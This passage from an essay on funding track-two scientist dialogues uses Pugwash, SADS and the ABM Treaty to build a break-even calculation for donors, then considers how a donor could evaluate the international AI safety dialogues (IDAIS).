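The end of SADS in 1975, when nobody took over from Ford, supports this. It is the closest this history comes to a test of what happens when a sponsor leaves. But it came after the ABM Treaty, when the two governments had been negotiating directly for years and a private forum was less urgent than in 1965, when other funders might have tried harder to save it.

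The need for private money was weaker again in the 1980s, when the National Academy of Sciences' talks began without money from the big new foundation programmes and Pugwash could rely on its hosts. Foundation money made the most difference to the seismic monitoring in Kazakhstan, which cost millions and would not have been funded by the Reagan administration.

### A break-even calculation

To work out how sure a donor needs to be, suppose one donor had given the American Pugwash group its full target of $50,000 a year for the ten years from 1963 to 1972. The total of $500,000, counted at 1963 prices, is about $5.3 million in 2026 dollars.

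This estimate of the benefit counts only the money that the ABM Treaty saved on missile defences. Foster's lower estimate for a major system was $15 billion, or about $160 billion in today's money. Neither country had firm plans for a full national defence by 1972, so most of that sum would not have been spent even without a treaty. The estimate therefore assumes that the treaty saved one per cent of it, or $1.6 billion. It also assumes a 50 per cent chance that the talks would not have happened without private money.

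The donor then breaks even if

chance that the talks made the difference = cost ÷ (saving × chance that the talks needed the money).

Here this is $5.3 million ÷ ($1.6 billion × 0.5), or about 0.7 per cent. The table shows the result under less favourable assumptions.

| Assumptions | Cost | Saving | Chance that talks needed the money | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $5.3 million | $1.6 billion | 50% | 0.7% |
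| Another sponsor would very probably have paid | $5.3 million | $1.6 billion | 10% | 3.3% |
| Ten times the cost | $53 million | $1.6 billion | 50% | 6.6% |
| A tenth of the saving | $5.3 million | $160 million | 50% | 6.6% |
| All three changes | $53 million | $160 million | 10% | Over 100%, so impossible |

The tenfold cost allows for SADS, the other national groups, the London office and dialogues that failed. People study Pugwash because it is famous, but a donor choosing in advance would also have paid for some dialogues that achieved nothing.

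Given the evidence from 1964 and 1967, a one-in-ten chance that the scientists made the difference does not seem too generous. That chance would justify the money under any one of the pessimistic assumptions, but not under two at once. The calculation leaves out the value of a lower risk of nuclear war, which was the donors' main reason for giving. Including it would greatly strengthen the case for the money, but nobody can say how much the treaty changed that risk.

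### What would count as evidence for the AI dialogues?

The organisers' accounts of IDAIS show that the scientists reached powerful people, including senior Chinese officials, and the row of silent observers shows something similar about SADS. But this evidence does not show whether anyone acted differently as a result.

The alert system that the American and Chinese governments proposed in September 2026 is encouraging for the donors, but both governments had many other reasons to worry about AI by then. To show that the donors' money contributed to the proposal, someone would have to find an official who first learned of the idea from an IDAIS statement or from a scientist who had attended an IDAIS meeting.

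An evaluator could more easily check whether companies do what IDAIS has asked of them, such as spending a third of their research budgets on safety or requiring human approval before a system improves itself. The evaluator could then ask staff at the companies that do either why they do it. But Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also give their warnings in public, so a company might have picked up the idea without the dialogue.

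The claim that the meetings would not happen without private funding may be harder to defend for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. In his 2023 talk on nuclear arms control, Evangelista noted that unofficial contacts between Americans and Soviets were rare during the Cold War, while American-Chinese contacts are extensive, so meetings between scientists are less "special". He also asked whether scientists have the same privileged access to Chinese leaders that they had to Soviet ones. A donor to IDAIS therefore has to show that IDAIS's meetings add something to the other ways Chinese and Western researchers meet.

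A fair evaluation would have to start before participants first meet. Evaluators could ask them in confidence then, and again a few years later, what they think about specific questions, such as whether AI systems should be allowed to improve themselves. Historians have no such record for Millionshchikov, only two Americans' impressions of how his views changed in 1964.

The evaluators would also need to interview officials on both sides, as MacArthur's evaluators interviewed officials about its nuclear grants, and check whether each proposal had already appeared elsewhere. They should also count the proposals that nobody took up. To judge what difference the money made, they could ask the hosts and the other funders what they would have done if the largest donor had refused, and ask the organisers what they would have cut. The costs should include what the Chinese partners spend, because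 leaving that out would understate the cost of the dialogue.

The hardest choice for a donor is when to judge the results. Ford had been paying for SADS for four years when the group met in Moscow in December 1967, and the ABM Treaty was still more than four years away. A donor who demanded results from each annual grant would probably have stopped funding it by then. But waiting eight years for every dialogue means spending a good deal on some that could never have succeeded.
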